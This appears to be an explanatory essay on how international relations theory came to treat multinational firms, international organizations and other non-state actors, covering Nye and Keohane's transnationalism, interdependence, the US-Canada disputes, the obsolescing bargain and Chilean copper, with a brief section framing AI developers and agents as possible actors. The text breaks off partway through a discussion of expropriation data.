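# How international relations theory adapted to multinational firms, international organizations and terrorist networks, and what carries over to AI systems

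## States and other actors in international relations theory before 1971

International relations theory is the branch of political science that tries to explain why countries go to war, what keeps the peace, when governments cooperate, and who prevails when they do not. Its founders built it around states. Since the early 1970s, scholars have argued over how much attention it should give to multinational firms, international organizations and terrorist networks. Artificial intelligence (AI) and the companies that build it now raise the same question.

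A theory of international relations deliberately focuses on a few causes that are supposed to matter across many cases and leaves out the rest. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in *Man, the State and War* (1959), sorted explanations of war by whether they placed the cause in human nature, in the internal make-up of states, or in the system that states form together. Theorists disagreed about where the cause lay, but almost all of them were trying to explain how states behave.

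The American political scientists Nye and Keohane (1971), in *Transnational Relations and World Politics*, described a state-centric view, in which what states do to one another explains most of world politics. On this view, states are actors with purposes and power, diplomats and soldiers act for them abroad, and the interaction of government policies produces the patterns that scholars study. Force and the threat of force are central to that interaction, so the struggle for power is what distinguishes politics among nations. Nye and Keohane thought that most political scientists and many diplomats accepted this view, and that economists and international lawyers were less likely to.

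### State, sovereignty and anarchy

A state is the political institution that holds sovereignty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* entry defines as supreme authority within a territory. Authority means a right to command that rests on an acknowledged source of legitimacy, today usually a body of law, so a gang that can force people to comply has power but not authority. "Supreme" means that nobody inside the territory ranks higher, which separates a sovereign from a police chief or a company executive. The authority is territorial in that people fall under it because of where they live, whatever their religion, family or tribe.

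No company is sovereign by this definition, however rich, because its managers work under the law of whichever country they are in. The definition covers legal standing but not how much influence a company has over events, and much of the later disagreement about firms comes from confusing the two.

Sovereignty also restricts other states, which may not interfere in a sovereign's government of its own territory. This immunity depends on their recognizing it, much as private property depends on a law against trespass. Scholars traditionally dated the system of mutually recognized states to the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years War in 1648, but a number of them now reject that date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the treaties do not prescribe a system of sovereign states, that important elements of statehood were much older, and that limits on sovereignty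 from above lasted long afterwards. When the European colonial empires broke up in the middle of the twentieth century, the state became the only form of polity ever to cover the world's entire land surface. The theorists of the 1950s and 1960s were writing as this happened, which partly explains why the state seemed to them the natural unit.

If every state is supreme at home and independent abroad, no authority stands above them all. Theorists call this condition anarchy. The reference entry *Anarchy in International Relations* separates three senses of the word: the lack of a common superior, chaos or disorder, and a horizontal relation between nominally equal sovereign states. The word misleads newcomers because the field relies on the first and third senses, not the second. States under anarchy trade, sign treaties and exchange ambassadors, but they have no court or police force with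 power over all of them to turn to when another state breaks its word.

The model for this idea came from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that individuals without a government live in a state of war. He meant that they are always disposed to fight, even when they are not fighting. Later writers applied the argument to states. Hobbes did not propose a sovereign above states, since insecurity between states need not make their citizens insecure at home.

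### Realism, liberalism and transnationalism

Realists stress competition and conflict. They see states as the principal actors, each concerned with its own security and struggling for power. The student guide published by E-International Relations lists their working assumptions: other bodies have limited power, each state acts as a single unit, its leaders pursue the national interest rationally, and states operate under anarchy. Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics among Nations* (1948) was a standard textbook for about a generation, traced the struggle to a human lust for power. Waltz later based realism on the structure of the international system instead.

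Liberals emphasize norms, interdependence and cooperation. Their predecessors between the world wars, known as idealists, put their hopes in international law backed by international organizations. Their ideas inspired the League of Nations (1920) and the Kellogg-Briand Pact (1928), which outlawed war. The British scholar E. H. Carr attacked the idealists in 1939, arguing that privileged groups invoke a "harmony of interests" to justify their own dominance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Realism in International Relations*, the League's failure to prevent the Second World War perhaps did more for realism than any theoretical argument.

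Transnationalists start from the contacts, coalitions and interactions across borders that governments' central foreign policy organs do not control. The school formed around the collection that Nye and Keohane introduced in 1971, though several writers had already abandoned the state-centric view, including John Burton in 1968 and Karl Kaiser in 1969. Nye and Keohane wrote that governments "remain the most important players in the game", but they objected that theorists who studied only governments missed part of world politics.

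Liberals as well as realists held the state-centric view. The League of Nations was an organization of states, and interwar liberals wanted states to behave better rather than wanting theorists to study other actors. Murray argued in *Internationalization of Capital and the Nation State* that liberal models of the international economy also treated the nation state as "the atom of the system", a rational unit modelled on economic man. He thought the rapid growth of international firms since 1945 had put that assumption in question.

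### Why other actors went into the "environment"

Theorists had noticed actors other than states well before 1971. The political scientist Arnold Wolfers's 1959 essay "The Actors in World Politics" named the Vatican and the Arabian-American Oil Company, the American-owned firm that produced Saudi Arabia's oil, among many "nonstate entities" that can on occasion affect the course of international events. When they do, he wrote, they become actors in the international arena and "competitors of the nation-state". He argued that they can do this because people identify themselves and their interests with corporate bodies other than the nation.

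Wolfers's two examples have little in common, which helps his case. The pope lost the Papal States in 1870 and ruled no recognized territory until the Lateran Treaty of 1929 created Vatican City, which covers about 109 acres. Whatever influence the Vatican has does not come from land or soldiers. The oil company had commercial assets and no claim to sovereignty. Wolfers also limited his claim with the phrase "on occasion," so a reader could accept everything he wrote and still think that states explain most of what happens.

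State-centric theorists used the term "environment" for things that shape politics between states without being part of it, such as geography, domestic politics and technology. Few people doubted that nuclear weapons had transformed international politics, yet a theorist could treat the weapons as part of the environment and study what states did once they had them. Scholars who noticed firms, churches and revolutionary movements often assigned them to the environment too and paid them little further attention. Nye and Keohane found the most striking neglect in the literature on NATO, where writers such as Henry Kissinger concentrated entirely on the policies of states.

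Scholars had respectable reasons for concentrating on states. Other actors seemed to have little direct political importance, and their indirect effects would show up anyway in the foreign policies of states. If an oil company persuaded Washington to take its side, for example, a scholar studying American policy would see the result. Nye and Keohane granted that this position had "a solid core of insight", since states have a near monopoly of large-scale organized force. But they objected that its conclusion rested partly on defining politics as the behavior of states, which means that a company cannot be a political actor whatever it does.

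The cases are ambiguous. Nye and Keohane thought that relations between Britain and Iran in 1951–53 and between the United States and Cuba in 1959–61 were difficult to understand without the international oil companies. They judged that the companies almost certainly made an existing conflict worse in both cases. But both were also disputes between governments, and a realist can still treat the companies as one source of the grievance between two states.

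They also cited George Modelski's figure that in 1965 about 85 businesses each had annual sales larger than the gross national product of some 57 voting members of the United Nations. The comparison shows that the firms were large, but it exaggerates their size because sales include the cost of everything a firm buys from others, while national product counts only the value that a country adds. Money also does not automatically bring political influence.

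Nye and Keohane also offered a better test, which is whether someone who knew the policies and capabilities of all the relevant governments could predict the outcome. If so, theorists can keep treating the other actors as part of the environment in which states act. Based on the case studies in their collection, Nye and Keohane thought that such a person often could not predict the outcome where transnational organizations were powerful.

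### Four responses to a new kind of actor

A theorist who finds an actor that the theory does not account for can ignore it, treat it as a tool of states, add it as an actor, or redefine the system.

Realists have some grounds for leaving out non-state actors. Laksmana (2013), in *Realism and Non-State Actors Revisited*, argues that realists mostly want to explain war, peace and relations among major powers, and that they omit non-governmental organizations and multinational firms because of this choice of question, without denying that such bodies exist or matter. The omission leaves realists unable to explain cases where those actors turn out to be important, and Laksmana concedes that realism as a whole has little to contribute on the threat from rebel and terrorist groups.

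A theorist can also recognize a non-state actor but attribute its conduct to a state. This explanation sometimes fits the evidence well. In the mid-1960s the United States tried to slow France's development of nuclear weapons by forbidding IBM-France to sell certain types of computer to the French government. The company's products mattered a great deal, but the purpose behind the ban was the US government's. Laksmana finds that most strands of realism treat non-state actors only as extensions of state power and interest. That view has difficulty explaining organizations that pursue policies of their own. The international oil companies, for example, tried to foster cooperation between the United States and the Arab world, and Nye and Keohane counted multinational businesses among the organizations that maintain "private foreign policies".

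The third response keeps states at the center and gives the new actor a causal role beside them. That role may be small. Laksmana points out that neoclassical realists, who explain foreign policy partly through a state's domestic politics, can include multinational firms as interest groups that pressure governments. The firm then affects the result only through a state. In a larger role, the firm bargains directly with foreign governments. Both versions make the theory less simple, and the theorist needs a rule for when to stop adding to it.

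Nye and Keohane proposed to redefine world politics as all political interactions between "significant actors", meaning any somewhat autonomous individual or organization that controls substantial resources and takes part in political relationships across state lines. A state qualifies, and a church or an oil company may too. They recognized that once politics includes more than what the state does, its limits are hard to define, a problem students of domestic politics had already encountered.

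The chapter *Transnational Actors and International Organizations in Global Politics* rejects the term "non-state actor" because it implies that states are dominant and everyone else secondary, leaves the position of intergovernmental organizations unclear, and groups together bodies with very different structures and resources. These objections are fair, particularly the last, since a finding about oil companies may not apply to terrorist groups. But the term is still in general use, and it does little harm as a label for any organization or group that affects world politics and is not a state. By this definition, international organizations are non-state actors even though states create them.

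The right response depends largely on two facts about the actor: whether it acts against the wishes of the states that might control it, and whether outcomes differ when it does. An organization that never departs from its home government's policy is a tool of that government, and one that constantly departs from it without affecting outcomes can be ignored. The choice between adding an actor and redefining the system is less a matter of fact, because it depends on how much complexity a theorist will accept for a better account.

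### Three meanings of "AI in world politics"

The same questions apply to AI, but the phrase "AI in world politics" can refer to three different things.

It can refer to AI developers, the companies that build and run advanced AI models. Scholars can ask the same questions about these firms that they asked about IBM and the oil companies: how far the home government controls the company, what the company has that other governments need, and whether it has its own foreign policy.

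AI can also be a tool of states or groups, as when an army uses it to analyze satellite images or a terrorist organization uses it to produce propaganda. The user is then the actor, and the AI is, like nuclear weapons, a technology that changes what actors can do. Such changes may be very large and may shift power between states, but state-centric theorists have always included them in their theories.

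The last category is AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by acting on other systems or people. Somebody sets the task, but the agent may choose steps that nobody specified, and some of those steps may cross borders. One AI model can fall under all three headings, as when a company sells it to a ministry that then leaves it to carry out a long task with little supervision. Analysts therefore need to identify whose conduct they are trying to explain in each case.

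Later sections test the theories against AI developers and AI agents. Whether a developer meets the definition of a significant actor is mainly a factual question. A large company plainly controls substantial resources, but its autonomy is open to doubt. AI agents fit the definition less easily because Nye and Keohane wrote it for individuals and organizations, and an AI agent is neither. They also defined politics as a relationship in which at least one actor "consciously employs resources" to change what others do, and nobody in 1971 had reason to examine the word "consciously".

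## Transnational relations and interdependence, 1971 to 1977

The 1971 collection that Nye and Keohane edited was a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. For two decades the journal had mostly published policy commentary and summaries of United Nations bodies' work. Nye and Keohane joined its editorial board in 1968, along with several other young scholars. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, a history of the field that studies politics and the world economy together, recounts that most of the papers at a 1969 conference on international organizations appalled Nye and Keohane because they contained so little theory. When colleagues invited them to show what they wanted instead, they organized a conference at Harvard in June 1970, and its papers became the special issue.

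The collection covered airlines, trade unions, nuclear energy, the Ford Foundation, the Roman Catholic Church and revolutionary movements, but firms had the most influence on its framework. The economist Raymond Vernon, then finishing a book on multinational companies, encouraged the two men to hold the conference. By Cohen's count, more than a third of the publications in the notes to their introduction concern such companies.

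### What counts as transnational

Nye and Keohane started from the movement of information, goods, money and people across borders. An interaction is interstate if governments alone start and sustain it, as they do most wars. It is transnational if at least one party is not acting for a government or an intergovernmental organization (a body whose members are states). The other party can still be a government. A private bank's loan to a foreign treasury is transnational, for example, while a loan between two countries' treasuries is interstate.

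They drew two diagrams to show the difference this makes. In the state-centric diagram, each of two societies has a line to its own government, and the governments have lines to each other and to an intergovernmental organization, so a company that wants something abroad has to go through its government. The fuller diagram adds lines that join the two societies directly and connect each society to the other's government and to the intergovernmental organization. An American oil company that asks Washington to put pressure on Saudi Arabia is taking part in domestic politics, which both diagrams include. If the company negotiates directly with the Saudi government, it is using a channel that appears only in the fuller diagram.

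Counting only border crossings would leave out much of what transnational organizations do abroad, since IBM's Brazilian subsidiary, for example, can deal with Brazilian customers and officials without anything crossing a border. Nye and Keohane therefore counted everything a transnational organization does outside its home country and excluded its business at home, such as a sale of IBM computers in Des Moines. This rule assumes that the organization has a home country, and most did. In the 1960s, foreigners made up 21 percent of the employees of 150 American multinationals but only 1.5 percent of their managers. Nye and Keohane expected such organizations to lose their special ties to one country only gradually, and often only under pressure from host governments.

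### Position and role

This definition sorts actors by whether they hold a post in a government, an intergovernmental organization or neither. Participants at the 1970 conference objected that people in government posts do not always act for their governments. American military officers sometimes worked with officers of allied countries against other parts of the American government. The agriculture ministers of the six European Economic Community countries shared expertise and farming constituents, and each fought with their own finance minister over the budget every year. Many of their colleagues in other ministries thought the agriculture ministers had become an exclusive club.

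Nye and Keohane accepted the point but still relied on position in their introduction, because anyone can find out what post an official holds. The same official may shift between acting for the government and acting on his own, and a researcher who tried to separate the two exactly would end up drawing an arbitrary line.

Nye and Keohane reintroduced the concept of role in the volume's conclusion, where they attacked the assumption that states act as units. Firms do not always act as units either. They cited the economist Charles Kindleberger's example of a major oil company that had no position on oil imports into the United States, an issue that seemed vital to it, because it could not reconcile the views of its own divisions.

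### Five effects on relations between governments

Nye and Keohane argued in their introduction that transnational relations make societies more sensitive to one another, so that a small policy change in one country can have large effects elsewhere. They described five effects of transnational relations. Only the fifth requires an organization that spans borders, since trade, travel or broadcasting can produce the other four.

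The first effect of contact across borders is to change attitudes. People who work abroad, buy a Fiat or watch foreign student protests on television may come to see other countries differently, and missionaries and advertisers set out to change minds. Nye and Keohane did not assume that this would produce harmony, since radicals can copy one another's tactics just as consumers can copy one another's tastes. Attitude change is also the hardest effect to connect to any particular government decision, and they supported it with examples but no measurements.

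Contact also links interest groups in different countries, an effect they called international pluralism. National associations with a common interest set up an organization to coordinate their work. That organization then encourages new national branches, which may try to influence their own governments. Scholars of European integration had already studied changing attitudes and cross-border interest groups, looking for ways these made governments more cooperative.

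A third effect is dependence, which makes some policies too damaging for a government to choose. A country that belongs to the world monetary system may be unable to run its own monetary policy without drastic changes to its economy. A poor country that relies on foreign companies for technology and capital may hesitate to adopt strongly nationalist policies. Even a totalitarian government that wants to keep pace in science may have to let its scientists read foreign journals and attend conferences abroad. Large states also have to consider the whole system, because if one of them withdraws from one arrangement, other states may retaliate and destroy the remaining arrangements.

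The fourth effect is that when dependence between two countries is unequal, the less dependent government gains a new means of influence. For example, the United States tried to slow France's nuclear weapons program through IBM-France. It had power over the subsidiary's American parent, so it could stop the computer sales without an ultimatum or a threat of war. The United States also used its influence over American multinationals to make its embargoes against China and Cuba apply abroad.

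The restriction may have delayed French weapons, but France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. The restriction also gave France a reason to rely less on American suppliers, and in 1966 the French government launched the Plan Calcul, a program to build a national computer industry. IBM was only a tool of the American government in this case, but a scholar who ignored the company would have missed how the United States pressured an ally.

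The fifth effect is the emergence of organizations with their own foreign policies, which may conflict with those of governments. Nye and Keohane had in mind revolutionary movements, trade unions, multinational firms and the Catholic Church. They also reported that about twenty banks had enough money to defeat the efforts of national monetary authorities, at least in the short run, even in very powerful countries. A government that expects a costly confrontation with such an organization may change its policy in advance, so researchers who count only open confrontations will underestimate these organizations' influence.

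### Politics and significant actors

To treat such organizations as political, Nye and Keohane needed a definition of politics that did not mention the state. They defined politics as relationships in which at least one actor "consciously employs resources, both material and symbolic", including threats and punishment, to induce others "to behave differently than they would otherwise behave". They defined world politics as all political interactions between significant actors, meaning actors that are somewhat autonomous, control substantial resources and take part in political relationships across state lines.

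Because Nye and Keohane's definition includes the word "consciously", an actor takes part in politics only when it intends to influence what others do. Hijackers who seize an airliner to win concessions are acting politically, and so is an oil company that works to keep a producing country stable. Bankers who sell a currency only because they expect it to fall are not, even if their sales force the government to devalue. An organization can therefore have large effects on world politics without taking part in politics in this sense.

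The conditions for being significant are looser, because "somewhat" and "substantial" set no threshold and the definition does not specify from whom the actor must be autonomous. IBM-France, for example, had considerable resources, but in the computer case it had little autonomy from Washington.

Nye and Keohane's evidence on resources included a comparison of 85 firms' sales with the national products of 57 United Nations members. Using sales can greatly exaggerate the firms' size. If a firm sells goods worth $1 billion a year and buys $700 million of parts and materials from other firms, it adds $300 million of value, and only that added value is comparable with a country's national product.

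By Nye and Keohane's figures, perhaps three-quarters of the world's multinational firms were American, as were 29 of the 32 foundations with assets above $100 million. A skeptic could conclude that "transnational relations" was largely a name for American influence. Nye and Keohane replied that since 1967 European companies had been increasing their direct investment in America faster than American firms were increasing theirs in Europe, and that the United States was not the center of the Catholic Church or of the revolutionary movements. They acknowledged that the network might mainly benefit the rich and strong. But they preferred to ask who gained and who lost in each case rather than use the word "imperialism", which people applied to almost any unequal relationship.

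### The control gap

Nye and Keohane began by asking how far governments had suffered a "loss of control", then decided that the phrase was misleading because it implies that governments used to be in control. They argued that governments have seldom controlled their surroundings for long when technology or large social forces were changing quickly, and that small and middle powers have always had to adapt. American policymakers may have had less control in 1971 than in the 1950s, but the 1950s were unusual.

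Governments had also become more ambitious. Before 1914 few of them tried to plan economic growth or promote full employment, so flows of money across borders disrupted few of their plans. A government with an employment target will see the same flows as a problem. Nye and Keohane called the difference between the control governments want and the control they can achieve the "control gap". It can widen even as governments become more capable, if their ambitions grow faster than their abilities.

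Cohen traces the idea to the economist Richard Cooper, who in 1968 described three ways interdependence threatens state power. It exposes national economies to more and larger shocks, makes policy goals harder to reach, and makes national authorities more likely to compete in ways that harm them all.

The control gap is a better description than loss of control, but it is harder to test because researchers have to measure what governments want as well as what they can do. A government that gives up a goal closes the gap without gaining any power. The gap can also differ between governments. Those at the center of transnational networks may gain control at the expense of those at the edge, as the United States did when it restricted IBM-France.

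### Transgovernmental relations

In 1971 Nye and Keohane used "transnational relations" both for the activities of private organizations and for dealings outside central control between officials of different governments. In a 1974 article in *World Politics*, they kept "transnational" for relations that involve nongovernmental actors and introduced "transgovernmental" for direct dealings between parts of different governments that cabinets or chief executives do not control or closely guide.

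For example, in a 1936 dispute over an American tax, a State Department official advised the Canadian government on how to defeat the US Treasury. Nye (1974), in *Transnational Relations and Interstate Conflicts*, reports that Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau told Canadian officials that his department, not the State Department, was handling the case. Under Secretary of State William Phillips meanwhile told Canada's foreign ministry that the State Department was trying to kill the tax, and that Canada should save its appeal to President Roosevelt for the right moment.

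Officials of two governments can also cooperate without opposing anyone. One American official described how he and a Canadian counterpart worked out a new approach to Great Lakes pollution on their own initiative. Their plan reached the president only because friendly items were needed for a summit communiqué. According to a State Department official, American and Canadian financial officials were so close in the 1960s that the State Department often could not take part in policy. These cases cast doubt on the assumption that a state has one policy, though they do not require theorists to add any new actor. Theorists need that assumption to explain outcomes by what "the United States" or "Canada" wanted.

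### Sensitivity and vulnerability

In their 1977 book *Power and Interdependence*, Keohane and Nye asked how dependence between countries affects power. They distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and severely a change in one country harms another while existing policies remain in place. Vulnerability is the harm that continues after the affected country has changed its policies.

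One of their examples involved two countries that each import 35 percent of their oil. To illustrate the distinction with invented figures, suppose each country uses 100 million barrels a year and the world price rises from $3 to $12 a barrel, roughly as it did in 1973–74. Each country pays an extra $315 million a year for its 35 million imported barrels, so the two are equally sensitive. One of them can then replace 25 million of those barrels with domestic fuel that costs the equivalent of $5 a barrel. It now pays $2 more than before on each of those 25 million barrels and $9 more on each of the 10 million it still imports, for an extra cost of $140 million. The other country has no substitute and still pays the extra $315 million, so it is more vulnerable.

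Keohane and Nye argued that vulnerability matters more for power than sensitivity does, because a country that can adjust without much harm can also threaten to change the rules. In the late 1960s both Britain and the United States were sensitive to foreigners' decisions to move money out of their currencies. Britain had no good way to change this, but the United States could stop exchanging dollars for gold with consequences it considered tolerable, and it did so in August 1971.

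The same reasoning underlies asymmetrical interdependence, mutual dependence in which one side would lose more than the other if the tie broke. Keohane and Nye took the idea from the economist Albert Hirschman, who showed in 1945 how governments can use unequal trade for political pressure. The side that would lose less can more credibly threaten to end the relationship, which gives it a potential advantage. Whether it gets what it wants also depends on how much each side cares about the issue, how united each side is, and whether leaders would accept the losses from carrying out the threat. The French computer program can be understood as an attempt to reduce vulnerability by developing an alternative supplier.

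### Complex interdependence and the Canadian and Australian cases

In a lecture from the mid-1970s, reissued as *Transnational and Transgovernmental Relations* (2025), Nye described the dominant approach to international politics as resting on powerful simplifying assumptions, among them that states act as coherent units and that military security is their main concern. In *Power and Interdependence* he and Keohane imagined a world in which such assumptions were false, and called it complex interdependence. It has three features:

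- Societies have many channels of contact, including informal ties between officials and the activities of private organizations.
- Issues have no fixed order of importance, so military security does not automatically come first.
- Governments do not use military force against one another over the issues in dispute.

As Cohen explains, they meant this as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified picture to compare with reality, not a description of the whole world. They thought relations among the rich democracies of North America, Western Europe and Japan came closest to it, while security still dominated relations between the American and Soviet blocs.

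In such a world, a powerful state should win fewer disputes on particular issues than its overall strength would suggest. It cannot use its army, and if it offers a concession on one issue to win on another, the domestic groups that would lose from the concession will resist. Weaker states may also find allies among private organizations or within the stronger state's government.

Nye tested this expectation on disputes between the United States and Canada, whose relations many scholars considered too friendly to be interesting. He listed conflicts from presidential papers, State Department publications and newspaper files, and kept those in which the two governments' aims were incompatible and the president was directly involved. He scored each conflict by which government's aims the outcome matched more closely, and asked about 30 present and former officials to correct his descriptions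 and scores. Between the world wars, the United States generally did better. In the conflicts of the 1950s and 1960s, Canada achieved its aims about as often as the United States did, although the American economy was more than ten times as large.

The negotiations over the 1965 automobile agreement suggest one reason. A Canadian minister bypassed General Motors' Canadian subsidiary and negotiated with the company's officials in New York. The agreement between the governments came with separate side agreements, and people in Ottawa told Nye that Canada would not have signed without them. Canadian negotiators also hinted that they could close their market as Mexico had. One said they could "point to our sombrero under the table". The host government used its access to a multinational firm to improve its position with the home government, whereas in the IBM-France case the home government had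 used a firm against the host.

Changes in American tactics fit the theory too. In a 1923 dispute over pulpwood, the American secretary of state threatened Canada with "retaliation of a far-reaching nature", and in a later dispute over pollution from a smelter, the United States tied the settlement to a trade agreement. For the postwar period, Nye found a published claim that Washington had linked one dispute to defense contracts in 1961, but he had difficulty confirming it in interviews. Private organizations did not matter in every dispute, however. In one over oil, the international companies gave Canada only mild support. Lobbying by refiners in the northern United States was more important, but they were influencing their own government, which the 1971 definition treats as domestic politics.

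In their book, Keohane and Nye compared Canada with Australia, another mid-sized, English-speaking ally of the United States. Australia was far from the United States, had fewer contacts with it below the level of government, and depended on it more visibly for security, so its relationship with the United States was further from complex interdependence than Canada's. The United States did better in its disputes with Australia than in those with Canada. Keohane and Nye concluded that overall American power explained the Australian outcomes fairly well but could not explain the Canadian ones.

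The comparison supports their argument only weakly. It covers a few dozen disputes between close allies, and Canada differed from Australia in several ways. For instance, Canada could expect American protection because of its location, so it may have had less reason to give way. Nye also found that outcomes tended to be closer to the aims of the government that made the first request, which suggests that the choice of which issues to dispute affected the score.

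His selection of cases is also a problem. He included only conflicts that directly involved the president, which excluded disputes over the American-owned Mercantile Bank and over trade with Cuba by American firms' Canadian subsidiaries. One would expect transnational firms to matter most in disputes like these. One Canadian official also objected that scoring separate conflicts misrepresented a continuous process.

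### Early objections

Some critics thought that the state-centric view, as Nye and Keohane described it, was a straw man. Nye replied in his lecture that a popular textbook did explain international politics with little circles and arrows. But a textbook drawing is weak evidence of what the best realists believed. Nye and Keohane had acknowledged in 1971 that sophisticated defenders of the state-centric view knew about other actors and left them out on purpose. Their better argument was that this simplification was no longer useful because the omitted actors affected too many outcomes.

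Realists disputed that as well. In 1970 Waltz had called national interdependence a myth, and Robert Gilpin argued in the special issue itself that firms depend on a political order that states create.

Complex interdependence also made no predictions by itself. Cohen points out that scholars could not use it directly to explain how states behave or how bargaining turns out. In 1987, Keohane and Nye called it a thought experiment and admitted they had not developed it enough. They also said they had meant to supplement realism, not to discredit it. Cohen considers this too modest, since they had persuaded scholars to study trade and finance as political subjects, issue by issue.

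The British scholar Susan Strange disagreed on a more basic point. In *Review of Robert O. Keohane and Joseph S. Nye* (1977), she suggested that international political economy was not a branch of international relations and should change what scholars mean by studying the global system. If she was right, adding firms and banks to a theory of relations between states would not be enough, because the theory would still start from those relations.

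## Multinational firms and governments, 1971 to the 2000s

Whether theorists had to start from firms as well as governments depended partly on whether multinational firms were in fact escaping governments' control. A multinational firm owns and manages operations in two or more countries. It acquires them through direct investment, which gives it control of a mine or factory abroad, whereas a buyer of foreign bonds gets only a claim to income. *The Political Economy of International Relations* (Gilpin 1987) puts American firms' accumulated direct investment abroad at $11.8 billion in 1950 and about $233 billion in 1984. American prices rose more than fourfold over that period, so the investment grew roughly fivefold in real terms.

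Many observers thought governments were losing power to multinational firms. *Sovereignty@Bay* (Kobrin, 2009) quotes the economist Charles Kindleberger's 1969 remark that the nation-state was "just about through as an economic unit". George Ball, a former American under secretary of state, had called the nation-state an old-fashioned idea, badly adapted to a complex world.

### Three forecasts

Gilpin (1975) compared three forecasts in *Three models of the future*, which he called sovereignty at bay, dependency and mercantilism. He took the first name from the title of Raymond Vernon's 1971 book. Vernon (1981) pointed out in *Sovereignty at Bay ten years after* that Gilpin had not listed him among the people who believed the first forecast.

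Those who did were mostly liberals. They argued that cheap transport and communications had made national economies too small to be efficient. They expected firms to move capital and technology to wherever they were most productive, and poor countries to gain factories, skills and exports. A government that kept the firms out would make its citizens poorer, so they expected governments to go on giving up control. Ball wanted to go further and release the largest firms from national control altogether. Governments would agree on a company law by treaty, and an international body would administer it.

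Dependency theorists agreed that firms were integrating the world economy but expected the result to be a hierarchy. The economist Stephen Hymer thought that headquarters, research and the best jobs would gather in a few rich cities while poor countries did the routine work. As Gilpin summarizes the charges, foreign firms set up small, inefficient branch plants, brought in machinery that employed few people, borrowed local savings and sent the profits home. They also wanted stable governments friendly to capitalism, which encouraged them to ally with local elites and authoritarian rulers. On this view, firms and the governments of rich countries belong to the same system of domination, so it makes little sense to ask whether firms or states are winning.

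Mercantilists hold that the economy serves the state. They expected governments to tax, restrict or expel foreign firms whenever national wealth and power required it, and to compete more openly for industry and raw materials as American dominance faded. Gilpin's own view was closest to theirs. In his essay for the 1971 special issue, he had found little evidence that the multinational firm, as an independent actor, had much effect on international politics.

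Gilpin based his position on an episode he had watched while living in France. In the 1960s President Charles de Gaulle tried to drive American companies out of the European Common Market but failed because West Germany would not support him. Gilpin concluded that the companies would have had to leave if the Germans had agreed. He saw the German refusal as part of an implicit exchange in which the United States defended West Germany militarily and West Germany defended American investment politically. He saw a similar exchange with Japan. He argued that American firms had spread within a political order that American power created after 1945, much as free trade had spread under British power in the nineteenth century.

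The episode is good evidence that European governments could have stopped the firms, but weaker evidence of an exchange, because West Germany also had economic reasons to want American factories. Firms that needed American power to expand did not necessarily do what Washington wanted afterwards. Gilpin conceded that the firms' interests had often conflicted with American foreign policy. He also thought that investment abroad could weaken the country it came from, which would mean that a government can sponsor firms whose success later reduces its own power. Kirkus Reviews (1975), summarizing his book *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation*, described firms collecting short-run profits while wealth and power move outward from the investing country.

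### How the obsolescing bargain works

Vernon was more interested in how the balance of power between one firm and one government changes over time than in who would win overall. He argued that a foreign firm's bargaining power falls once it has sunk its investment, and he called this the obsolescing bargain. He developed the idea for mines and oil fields.

Before a foreign mining firm invests, it has capital, technical skill and access to foreign buyers that the government lacks, and it can still go to another country. Nobody knows yet whether the ore is worth mining, so the government has to offer generous terms. Once the mine is running, the ore's quality is known and the firm cannot move the mine. Local engineers and officials learn the business. The original terms now look like a gift to foreigners, and the government can demand better ones.

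Suppose a mine costs $400 million to build and has an even chance of failing completely. If it succeeds, it has annual sales of $200 million and annual running costs of $80 million for ten years, which leaves a surplus of $120 million a year. Ignoring interest, the firm breaks even on average only if a successful mine earns it $800 million, or $80 million a year. The government can therefore ask for at most $40 million a year in tax.

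The mine succeeds, and after two years the government raises the tax to $100 million a year, leaving the firm $20 million a year. Over the ten years the firm will receive $320 million, less than the $400 million it spent, and it would never have invested if it had expected this. But closing the mine would not bring back the $400 million, and the firm would lose the $160 million still to come, so it keeps the mine open and pays the tax. The government's supporters can point out that the firm would have doubled its money under the old terms, which is true of this mine but ignores the ones that failed.

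In the same example, the government's options are limited by how well it could run the mine itself. If state managers could run it for a surplus of only $90 million a year, the government would do better to tax the firm than to seize the mine. If they could make $115 million, seizure would pay, at least before any compensation. The government also has to be careful if it wants a second mine, because a firm that expects the same treatment will refuse to invest. The firm would spend $400 million and receive $320 million from a success and nothing from a failure, an average of $160 million.

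### Chilean copper

The political scientist Theodore Moran traced this process through several decades of Chilean copper mining in *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1974). Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, owned the largest mines. As Chileans learned more about copper, their governments took a larger share of the profits, which is what Vernon's argument implies. But in 1955 Chile cut the companies' taxes because it still needed their money to expand production. When the new investment disappointed Chileans, even conservative politicians lost patience. The state bought 51 percent of Kennecott's main mine in 1967, and in 1971 the Chilean Congress voted unanimously to nationalize the industry.

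Moran also showed that a firm can prepare for the loss of its bargaining power. Kennecott financed its last expansion through insured loans and long-term sales contracts with lenders and customers in several countries, so a seizure would hurt them too. Kennecott still lost the mine, but in the fight over compensation it had allies that Anaconda lacked.

The obsolescing bargain explains why Chile was able to take the mines, but it explains less well why Chile did so when other countries with similar leaders did not. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, compared President Salvador Allende, who completed the nationalization, with Juan Perón of Argentina, João Goulart of Brazil and Víctor Paz of Bolivia. All four were attracted to state ownership and had armies that at first deferred to them. Kennedy found that the important difference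 was the role of foreign firms. In Chile they dominated an industry that the whole country depended on, while in the other three countries the state had already taken over such industries or foreigners had never controlled them.

### Counting the seizures

Stephen Kobrin, a management scholar, collected data on expropriations in developing countries from 1960 to 1979. He counted them by "act", meaning the forced sale or surrender of any number of foreign-owned firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. He chose this unit because firms are hard to compare across countries. In a count of firms, Sri Lanka's seizure of 233 tea estates would far outweigh Chile's seizure of Anaconda, although Anaconda was a huge company. The drawback is that an act may involve one small factory or an entire oil industry.

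Kobrin's yearly count of seizures reached 83 in 1975 and fell to 17 in 1979. Not all forecasters recognized the decline. The 1980 article *Sources of change in Third World regimes for foreign direct investment, 1968-1976* used data on recent seizures to suggest that governments' assertion of control would stay important for international business. Seizures then almost stopped, and Minor (1994) found that the decline continued through 1992.

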